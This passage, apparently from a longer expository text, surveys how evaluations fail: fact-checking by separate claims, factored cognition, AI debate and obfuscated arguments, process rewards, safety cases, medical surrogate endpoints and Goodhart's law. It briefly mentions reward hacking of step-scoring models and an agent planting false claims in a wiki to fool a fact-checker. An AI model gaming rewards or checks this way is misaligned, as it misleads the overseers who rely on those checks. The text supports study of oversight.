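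Adding up verdicts on separate claims assumes that a text made of true claims is accurate. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, show how this assumption fails when people share a name. When they asked Llama-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley, it gave the birth year of a swimmer with that name and the death date of an American football figure, as if they were one man. Wikipedia supports each claim, so the biography had a FActScore of 100%.

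Their repair groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, finds the Wikipedia page that fits the group best, and checks the whole group against that page alone. Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | Score after grouping |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

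Grouping reversed the order of Llama and Tulu. Llama was good at copying sentences from its sources, which kept its individual claims accurate, while Tulu was better at keeping different people separate. An automatic version of the repair ranked the models correctly but gave Llama 86.4%, so it missed about half the drop that human evaluators found. The method also relies on Wikipedia having a separate page for each person. On the open web, a system would first have to work out which pages are about the same Dick Hanley.

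The order of events can mislead in a similar way. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent toward Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, even though every event in the summary happened.

Zheng and colleagues built the MontageLie benchmark from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A model split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary that presented them in the shuffled order. The researchers then measured how often a check gave a faithful summary a higher score than a shuffled one. Guessing would give 50%. FActScore scored 50.45%, so it could not distinguish the two. GPT-4o mini scored 64.23% when it judged the whole summary at once.

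Their repair, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions, checks both, and compares the order of the supported events with their order in the source. The score is

α × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported)

where α is the share of claims that are events. The order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. For example, suppose a summary has eight events and two descriptions, all supported, but half of the event pairs are in the wrong order. FActScore gives it 1.0, and DoveScore gives it 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

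DoveScore reached 65.25% on the benchmark, much higher than FActScore but only one point above the judge that read the whole summary. On the most lightly shuffled summaries, it did slightly worse than that judge. DoveScore and the judge both used GPT-4o mini, and newer models may detect changes in order more reliably.

Neither repair catches false causal claims in general. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, so a system that extracts only those two will accept the sentence. A system could also extract the causal link as a third claim and reject it. Extracting the link is harder when the text only suggests it, as in "The hospital appointed a new director in March. By June, three surgeons had resigned."

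*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes this as a difference between what a text states and what readers infer from it. Splitting a text into separate claims can keep every statement true and still lose the inference. According to the survey, the problem is less serious for arithmetic, and a system called VeriFin, which checks financial claims against company filings, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims. But a correct figure can still mislead, for example if a company reports its profit without saying that most of it came from selling its headquarters.

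## Dividing a task or an argument into steps

A fact-checker who splits a report into claims still needs somebody to judge what the claims add up to. *Factored cognition* is the hypothesis that this larger judgment can be divided too. People would build a judgment too large for one evaluator out of many small ones, each made by somebody who doesn't see the whole problem. This depends on three premises:

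- The task divides into smaller questions whose answers settle the large one.
- Somebody can answer each small question without seeing the rest.
- Correct answers to the small questions combine into a correct answer to the large one.

If all three hold, people could supervise AI systems on work that nobody could check as a whole. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes describes amplification, a training method based on this idea. You train a model to imitate you doing small tasks. You then use that model to help you with the parts of a larger problem, train a second model to imitate the two of you working together, and repeat. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) notes that methods for supervising more capable AI systems have had few practical tests.

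### Judging an argument one step at a time

The research organization Ought tested the hypothesis with arguments about film reviews (*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, 2020). An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who hadn't read the review then saw one step at a time and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

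The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. When judges saw only the main claim, they did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones, so it was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. But the researchers chose the passing mark after seeing the data, and with another plausible mark the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Arguments with quotations but no subclaims did about as well as those with both.

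The mistakes show how each premise can fail. One review described the troubles of a character named Ruth in a paragraph that was positive as a whole, but no single sentence conveyed much about the film's quality, so the judgment didn't divide into short quotations. Another argument claimed a film was about high-school activists and quoted the words "kids" and "brats". The judges couldn't see another part of the review, which mentioned that one of the activists was a college graduate.

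In a third case, the subclaims didn't support the main claim, which was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer had emphasized the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading. But the reviewer was pleased with the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. Judges missed the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out, because no quotation shows that something is missing.

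Requiring every step to pass also makes it easy to reject good arguments. If judges accept a sound step 85% of the time, they will accept a sound argument with four steps only 52% of the time. Longer arguments would do worse unless judges became more reliable on each step. Ought's judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

### Summarizing a book from summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize novels that averaged over 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts. They looked only at the text the model had received for that step, which at higher levels was other summaries. Getting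 the same feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries were much worse than the human ones on average, but more than 5% received a 6 and more than 15% a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes received too. Whole-book summaries received lower ratings than any individual step.

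Mistakes could pass from one level to the next because people compared each summary only with the text directly below it. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote "her hand in marriage". A person checking the next level would see a proposal in that summary and accept a higher-level summary that repeated it.

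A book summary can also fail when every chapter summary it is built from is good. Suppose a wife's resentment grows through 30 small incidents, each too minor to belong in a chapter summary. The chapter summaries rightly omit them, so the book summary misses the main theme. The team gave the model summaries of earlier passages as context, but these couldn't show that a minor detail would matter later, as often happens in a mystery. GPT-3 needed books to be divided because it could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Current models can take in a whole novel, so they no longer need this division for most books, but a person still needs it to check their summaries without reading the book.

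### A million steps without an error

Dividing a task works much better when rules determine each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong will typically fail after about 100 moves.

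The researchers asked for each move separately and gave the model only the information it needed for that move. They repeated the question until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, and discarded answers with warning signs such as a faulty format. If each vote is independently correct with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the correct answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

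With p = 0.99 and k = 3, about one move in a million is wrong, so the chance of a perfect solution is about 34%. Raising k to 4 increases that chance to about 99%. The system completed the puzzle without an error, using relatively small models.

This is strong evidence that division and voting can make a model carry out a long procedure reliably, but weak evidence about judgment, because the researchers defined the steps in advance and correct moves in this puzzle always combine into a correct solution. Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. In Ought's experiment, 9 false claims passed with the second passing mark, 8 of them partly because judges overlooked missing evidence. If most judges overlook the same gap, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

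### Supervising each step of reasoning

Developers can also train a model on the steps of its reasoning. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, while a *process reward* adds up scores for the steps. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, outcome rewards don't show which step caused a failure. They also give full marks to a solution in which two mistakes cancel out.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes two early comparisons of feedback on steps with feedback on outcomes. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that getting correct reasoning as well as a correct answer required feedback on the steps, although reward models trained only on outcomes learned to approximate such feedback. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model and harder math problems, and found that reward models trained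 on steps were better at picking out correct solutions than those trained on outcomes, especially when there were many solutions to choose from.

The main drawback is the work of labeling steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common automatic substitute. A model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. The score therefore depends on the problem's difficulty and the model's ability to fix errors, as well as on whether the step is correct. Suppose a solution to 17 × 24 begins with "17 × 20 = 350", which should be 340. If six of eight continuations correct the mistake and reach 408, the wrong step scores 0.75. A correct first step in a very hard problem might score 0.125 because only one of eight continuations succeeds.

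In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train a model to check solutions step by step without using step labels. The model checks the steps and then predicts whether the final answer is correct, and only that prediction earns a reward. Careful checking should lead to better predictions, so training should encourage it. A small model trained on just 3,200 solutions did well on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in reasoning. A separate test like this is necessary because a model that picks the wrong step as the mistake still earns the reward if it predicts the outcome correctly.

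Process rewards can also make training worse. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that the models that score steps can be biased and open to reward hacking, and *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) says that step feedback can lead to needlessly long reasoning. One precaution is to reward good reasoning only if the final result is correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* mentions a method that does this for programming tasks.

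The automatic methods in this section all rely on a known outcome. A question such as whether a hospital should close a ward doesn't have one, so developers would have to pay people to label the steps, and those people could make the same mistakes as Ought's judges.

### Flaws that nobody can find

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In a recursive debate, one system divides its argument into subclaims and the other chooses one to challenge. They repeat this until they disagree about something the judge can check directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2025) gives the example of a large software change, where the dispute might narrow to which version of a library the live system uses. An argument that splits in two at each of 20 levels has over a million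 endpoints, but the judge has to check only one.

Debate works only if the challenger knows where the flaw in an argument is. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* tested debate with human debaters on questions, many of them about physics. A dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, which both sides know is flawed but neither can say where.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who denies this can choose a number X and claim there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without making progress on finding the factors. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because nearly all the smaller ranges contain no factor.

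To build an argument of this kind, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and supports their answer, then repeat this with other subclaims. After enough rounds, a debater with a wrong answer will have collected several false claims that support it. A judge might learn to distrust such arguments if they shared a recognizable feature, but Barnes and Christiano found none in the physics arguments.

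Random checks can easily miss a rare error. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge checks ten, there is a 99% chance that the judge will find no errors, which is also what would happen with a sound argument. Debaters also can't always write out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own computation may be short while the version a person can check is too long to produce. Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that judges can trust only arguments that are small enough to search for errors or that still hold when a few steps are wrong. They believe that many important decisions don't have such arguments. For example, an expert may be justifiably 90% confident because of long experience, but unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can verify.

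### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the challenger no longer has to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, divides her argument into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim to debate next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns a reward only if she is right about the direction, and the reward is larger for larger errors. In the last round, Bob's error is measured against a human judgment. In earlier rounds, his probability for a claim is measured against what his probabilities for its subclaims imply.

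Suppose Alice's argument needs all ten of its subclaims, and both players know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance and the conclusion a 0% chance, and these probabilities are consistent. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, where Bob is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten smaller claims again, his next error is at most 1 point. So Alice can't gain much by hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

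An honest Alice can win, assuming that she can answer every question her division of the problem raises and that her argument is *stable*. In a stable argument, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a small number. If an argument needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because a 1% risk of error in each can add up to 10%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong at once for the claim to be false, so ρ is 4.

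Bob can defeat an unstable argument even when it is correct. The method therefore protects the judge from obfuscated arguments but also loses some correct ones, particularly long chains in which every step matters. A proof assistant can check such a chain, but only if it is written in a formal language.

The theorem also has practical limitations. It guarantees an honest Alice a reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is only 1/4,096, while the last round alone can give a reward of up to 1. Bob's computation grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten, but using fewer subclaims requires more levels, which can shrink the guaranteed reward. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the researchers later found and fixed the error.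 Researchers still need to test whether training real models this way works.

### Safety cases and the loss of a Nimrod

Engineers have long divided large judgments about safety into smaller ones. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The top claim might be that an aircraft is safe to fly. That claim could rest on the subclaims that engineers have identified every serious hazard and that they have controlled each one. Engineers can then divide the second subclaim into one for each hazard.

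On September 2, 2006, the British reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked or overflowed and reached a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the official inquiry's report, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

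In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the 2009 report's summary, Haddon-Cave calls the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, handed over its work in 2004 with 40% of the hazards still marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and hazard H73, a catastrophic fire involving the hot pipe, was marked as both. BAE did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. The defense ministry's project team later classed H73 as "Tolerable", and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports. Army Technology reported that the project team's leader told the inquest the explosion risk was graded "improbable".

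Dividing the problem had put the fatal hazard on the list, but nobody assessed it properly. Ought's rule, which rejects a claim if any step fails, would have rejected this safety case because of the open hazards alone. But the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe, and treated the analysis as paperwork. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) criticized safety cases that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and warned of "false comfort" in large, complex diagrams. The air and ground crews at the Nimrods' base had no part in writing the Nimrod safety case. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but recommends shorter ones, written with the people who operate and maintain the equipment.

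Careful work on each part can still miss hazards that arise between parts. *Zonal Hazard Analysis*, guidance from the British defense ministry, warns that a system with a low risk on its own may create new hazards when installed next to another. The Nimrod aircraft's hot pipes dated from about 1969 and 1979, and its permanent refueling equipment from about 1989. Someone who assessed the pipes and the refueling equipment separately could have missed the danger of having both.

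*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a similar difficulty in assessing whether an advanced AI system is safe. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If all five rely on the same assumption and fail together whenever it is false, the chance is 1 in 10. Each test report can be accurate about its own 10% risk in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires comparing the tests, which a reviewer who sees only one of them can't do.

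## When a surrogate can stand in for its target

Suppose a hospital wants patients to understand the letters it sends them, and scores each letter by how short its sentences are. Before relying on this surrogate, the hospital could check three things:

- *Correlation*: letters with higher scores tend to be easier to understand.
- *Ranking*: whenever one letter scores higher than another, patients understand it better.
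- *Intervention*: changes that raise a letter's score also make it easier to understand.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Suppose letters from five departments score 10, 20, 30, 80 and 81, and patients correctly answer 12%, 19%, 31%, 82% and 78% of questions about them. The correlation is 0.998 because the score separates the bad letters from the good ones, but the fifth department has the highest score even though patients understand the fourth department's letters best.

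A correct ranking doesn't guarantee that interventions will work either. Careful writers may use short sentences and explain medical terms. If patients benefit only from the explanations, a program that cuts every sentence in half will raise the scores without helping anyone. Similarly, Viswanathan and colleagues found that a reward model could predict people's preferences better than checklists did and still be less reliable for training.

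Medical researchers have studied the intervention condition most closely, because they often measure something like blood pressure instead of waiting to see how long patients live.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats that start too early in its main pumping chambers. By the 1980s doctors knew that survivors with these extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. It was plausible that the beats caused the deaths, because *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* explains that they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping properly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats, and over 250,000 Americans a year took them after a heart attack (Fleming and Powers, 2012, *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*).

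The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. Its patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. The researchers first used a heart monitor to find a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats, choosing from encainide, flecainide and moricizine. By March 30, 1989, they had recruited 2,309 patients and suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. They randomly gave these 1,727 patients either the drug that had worked or a placebo, so the main comparison included only patients in whom the surrogate had already improved.

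The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months, during which 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. In the final count (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Doctors had hoped to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but 43 patients on the drugs died from it, compared with 16 on placebo.

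Doctors had good reasons to trust the surrogate. It predicted deaths among survivors of heart attacks, it had a plausible mechanism, and the monitor showed that the drugs were suppressing the beats. The harm was hard to notice without a comparison group. At these rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would have seen about one extra death in ten months, and some patients with damaged hearts die whatever their treatment. Fleming and Powers think the drugs probably had other, harmful effects that a count of extra beats didn't measure, but the trial didn't establish how the drugs caused harm.

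*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have extended the trial's result too far, from people who had recently had a heart attack to people with other heart conditions that the trial didn't study.

### The Prentice criterion

In the same year, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed an exact definition of a valid surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989). An *endpoint* is an outcome that researchers use to compare treatments in a clinical trial. Under his definition, a surrogate is valid for a particular set of treatments if a test of whether the treatments differ on the surrogate is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint.

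His main condition is that once you know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they received tells you nothing more about the target. If S is the surrogate, T the target and Z the treatment, this means

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Prentice writes the condition in terms of death rates over time:

λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t))

Here λ is the death rate at time t, S(t) is the history of the surrogate up to then, and x is the treatment. He adds that the surrogate must help predict the target, and that a treatment's effects on the surrogate must not cancel out and leave average risk unchanged.

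The simplest case has a yes-or-no surrogate and a yes-or-no target. Let s be the share of patients with a good surrogate result, b their chance of a good outcome, and a the chance for everyone else. The overall share of good outcomes is then

a + (b − a)s

Prentice's main condition requires a and b to be the same under every treatment. If they are, and b is larger than a, any treatment that raises s also raises the share of good outcomes, so the surrogate meets the intervention condition.

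The criterion is hard to establish because it fails if any treatment affects the target by a route that bypasses the surrogate. If the surrogate were tumor size, a cancer drug that shrinks tumors but damages the heart would violate it. Researchers can look for such effects in a study that measures both the surrogate and the target, but then they already know what the treatment does to the target and don't need the surrogate for it. To use the surrogate for a new treatment, they have to argue that it works in the same way. Prentice notes that blood pressure might be a suitable surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

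Even defining the surrogate can be hard. Prentice considers comparing screening programs by diagnoses of "advanced" breast cancer instead of waiting to count deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women outside it have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrow enough that women within it have the same risk whether or not they were screened. Widening the definition to meet the first requirement makes it harder to meet the second.

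Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about whether many surrogates would meet his criteria. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for researchers, describes the criteria as important in concept but of limited practical use.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can make the target worse even when it improves a surrogate that has a positive effect on the target. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) call this the "surrogate paradox" in *Criteria for surrogate end points*.

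Suppose a hospital has a chatbot that advises patients about new medicines. The target is that patients do the right thing, and the surrogate is whether the chatbot's answer lists warning signs. The hospital instructs the chatbot to list warning signs more often, then compares 100 answers from before the change with 100 from after.

| | Answers | Patients who did the right thing |
|---|---|---|
| Before, with warning signs | 50 | 40 (80%) |
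| Before, without warning signs | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| After, with warning signs | 90 | 54 (60%) |
| After, without warning signs | 10 | 2 (20%) |

The share of answers that list warning signs rises from 50% to 90%. Patients who get these answers do much better than those who don't, both before and after the change. But the number of patients who do the right thing falls from 60 to 56.

The new instruction also made all the answers longer, so more patients missed the sentence telling them what to do. This is the path that bypasses the surrogate. If the warning signs had been the only change, the formula above would give 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.76, or 76 patients, which is a gain of 16. But the extra length lowered the rate by 20 percentage points for both kinds of answer, which more than canceled the gain.

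Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. Across all 200 answers, 67% of patients did the right thing when the answer listed warning signs and 37% when it didn't. To find the problem, the hospital has to compare answers with the same surrogate result from before and after the change. Among answers that listed warning signs, the share of patients who did the right thing fell from 80% to 60%, which violates Prentice's main condition.

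Fleming and Powers describe the Normal Hematocrit Trial, which gave 1,233 patients with kidney failure either a standard or a high dose of a drug that raises hematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells. At both doses, patients with higher hematocrit were less likely to die. The high dose raised hematocrit but increased the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, partly because it made blood clots more likely.

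Even a perfect correlation within each group would not rule out the paradox. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) explains that the surrogate and target can have an exact straight-line relationship in both groups, but with a different slope in each. In a trial of the drug finasteride, fewer men got prostate cancer on the drug than on placebo, but a larger share of the cancers in the drug group were high-grade, which are more likely to kill. The number of cancers therefore couldn't show whether the drug would prevent deaths.

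A surrogate can also miss a real benefit. Fleming and Powers mention a trial of interferon for a rare immune disorder, in which the drug reduced serious recurrent infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on how well patients' cells killed bacteria. The researchers had considered using that laboratory measure as their main endpoint.

### Construct validity

Researchers can't count good medical advice or reasoning ability the way they count deaths. Psychologists faced this problem with personality tests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such an attribute a *construct*. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct.

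Since no single outcome defines the construct, Cronbach and Meehl recommend listing what should be true if the test measures it and checking as many of these predictions as possible. They imagine a test that might measure either anxiety or academic ambition. The evidence favors anxiety because the test's scores correlate at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense a person is, but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

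Under this approach, a formula for grading essays can disagree with a panel of teachers without that necessarily counting against the formula. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first took thermometers seriously because their readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold. People came to trust thermometers more than their own sense of touch because the instruments also agreed with one another and revealed regular patterns, such as stable melting points. Similarly, if a formula's marks predicted students' later writing better than the panel's marks did, that would be evidence for the formula even where the two disagreed.

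*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes reliability (whether repeated measurements agree) from seven aspects of construct validity. The table applies these to a rubric score for medical advice.

| Aspect | What to ask about the score |
|---|---|
| Face | Do high-scoring answers look good to a doctor? |
| Content | Do the criteria cover everything relevant and nothing else? |
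| Convergent | Does the score agree with other well-tested measures of good advice? |
| Discriminant | Does it avoid tracking unrelated features, such as length? |
| Predictive | Does it predict things outside the rubric, such as whether patients take a drug correctly? |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores fit what people already have good reason to believe, such as that specialists give better advice than students? |
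| Consequential | What happens when people start using the score? |

Jacobs and Wallach apply several of these questions to software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software used the future cost of a patient's care as a surrogate for how much care they needed. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care. In one system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health. Checking the predictions only against later costs would not have revealed this.

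Agreement between two measures is weak evidence that either is valid if both have the same fault. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of two scores for the risk of reoffending that both treat arrests as crimes. Similarly, two model judges that both score long answers higher would agree because of that shared bias. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to model judges, treats systematic errors like this as a problem of validity and random errors as a problem of reliability.

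Developers often skip these checks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better could count as evidence. 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One of their examples, on content validity, is a math exam taken without calculators. Its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so it wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

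### Designing a validation study

A validation study for a converted task has to compare the surrogate with separate judgments of the target. The judges shouldn't see the surrogate score or use the rubric, because otherwise they would partly be grading the surrogate again. Several judges should assess the same work, so researchers can tell how much of any disagreement with the surrogate comes from the judges. METR took similar precautions when it compared software tests with maintainers' decisions.

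The study also needs a range of systems, including some of similar quality. If it compares only very weak systems with very strong ones, almost any score will correlate highly with the target, as in the five-department example. A developer choosing between two good systems needs to know whether the score can rank those two.

Finally, the study should include both systems trained on the surrogate and systems that were not. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same check for coaching. If coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test and also improves their schoolwork, the higher scores reflect a real change. If only the scores rise, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. For an AI system, researchers can measure the surrogate and the target before and after training and compare the two changes.

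They can also test Prentice's condition directly by taking answers with the same rubric score from trained and untrained systems and checking whether judges rate them equally. If judges accept about 70% of answers with a given score, estimating the difference to within 5 percentage points takes about 650 independent judgments for each kind of system. With fewer judgments, a real difference might not show up as statistically significant.

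One before-and-after comparison is little evidence of what other changes would do. The evidence for blood pressure as a surrogate came from randomized trials that together included about 500,000 patients, according to Fleming and Powers. Researchers plotted each trial's effect on blood pressure against its effect on heart attacks, strokes and similar events, and checked several classes of drug separately. Lower blood pressure was a very good predictor of fewer strokes, a less accurate one for heart attacks and a poor one for heart failure. A rubric might likewise predict whether medical advice is accurate but not whether patients can follow it, so researchers need to state exactly which target they tested.

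A surrogate that works for one kind of intervention can fail for another. Statins improve cholesterol levels and reduce deaths from heart disease. Torcetrapib, which works differently, also improved cholesterol levels, but its trial ended early because more of the patients taking it died, possibly because the drug raised blood pressure. A developer who has validated a rubric for changes to a model's instructions would therefore need a new study before using it as a training reward.

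## How optimization pulls a surrogate away from its target

A surrogate that does well in a validation study can still fail once people start optimizing it. This is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here "target" means the score people aim for, not what they want from the task. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the law is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The law doesn't explain why this happens or how much harm to expect.

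### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that inflate it. If a developer generates 100 summaries of a report and keeps the one that a model judge scores highest, that summary is probably good, but its score is probably too high.

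In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization pushes the score into a range where its old relationship with the target no longer holds. Suppose researchers test a rubric on medical answers of 50 to 300 words and find that longer answers meet more criteria and help patients more. Training might then produce 3,000-word answers that meet every criterion but that few patients finish.

In *causal* Goodhart, raising the surrogate doesn't improve the target even though the two were correlated, as with the program that shortens sentences in hospital letters without explaining the medical terms.

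Rewarding a step toward a goal can also keep a system from pursuing the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the score is correct except for a small reward at an intermediate step. The reward at the final goal is 20 times as large, but after reaching it, the system receives little reward for a very long time. The system therefore gets the highest average score by staying at the intermediate step. Similarly, a rubric that gives points for follow-up questions might teach a medical chatbot to keep asking questions instead of giving advice.

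In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the choice of surrogate. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. If an agent knows that a fact-checker will compare its report with a wiki, it could add its false claims to the wiki first.

### Drift without optimization

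All four forms require optimization, but a surrogate can also drift from its target when circumstances change. Suppose a hospital's rubric gives its chatbot points for recommending a walk-in clinic, and the clinic then starts requiring appointments. The chatbot's answers and scores stay the same, but the clinic now turns away patients who follow the advice.

The hospital could find out which kind of drift has occurred by keeping some old answers and asking doctors to judge them again. If the doctors now rate them lower, circumstances have probably changed, although the doctors' standards may have changed instead. If the doctors rate the old answers as they did before but judge new answers with the same scores to be worse, optimization is the more likely cause.

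### Selection with small errors and large ones

Regressional Goodhart has a simple mathematical model. Let the surrogate be

S = T + E

where T is the target and E is an independent error. Suppose both follow normal distributions with an average of 0, and their standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the expected target at a given score s:

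s × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)) = s × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8s

An answer with a score of 3 therefore has an expected target value of 2.4. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers, its score will average about 2.80 and its target value about 2.24. A perfect judge would pick an answer with an average target value of about 2.51, so the developer gets most of the possible gain.

In this model a higher score always means a higher expected target, so the errors make optimization less effective but never harmful. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because people can correct for it with Bayes' rule, here by multiplying the score by 0.8. The correction matters most when some scores are less reliable than others. If the error has a standard deviation of 1 on a difficult topic, the multiplier is 0.5. A score of 3 on that topic then has an expected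 target of 1.5, which is lower than the 2.0 expected from a score of 2.5 on an easier topic.

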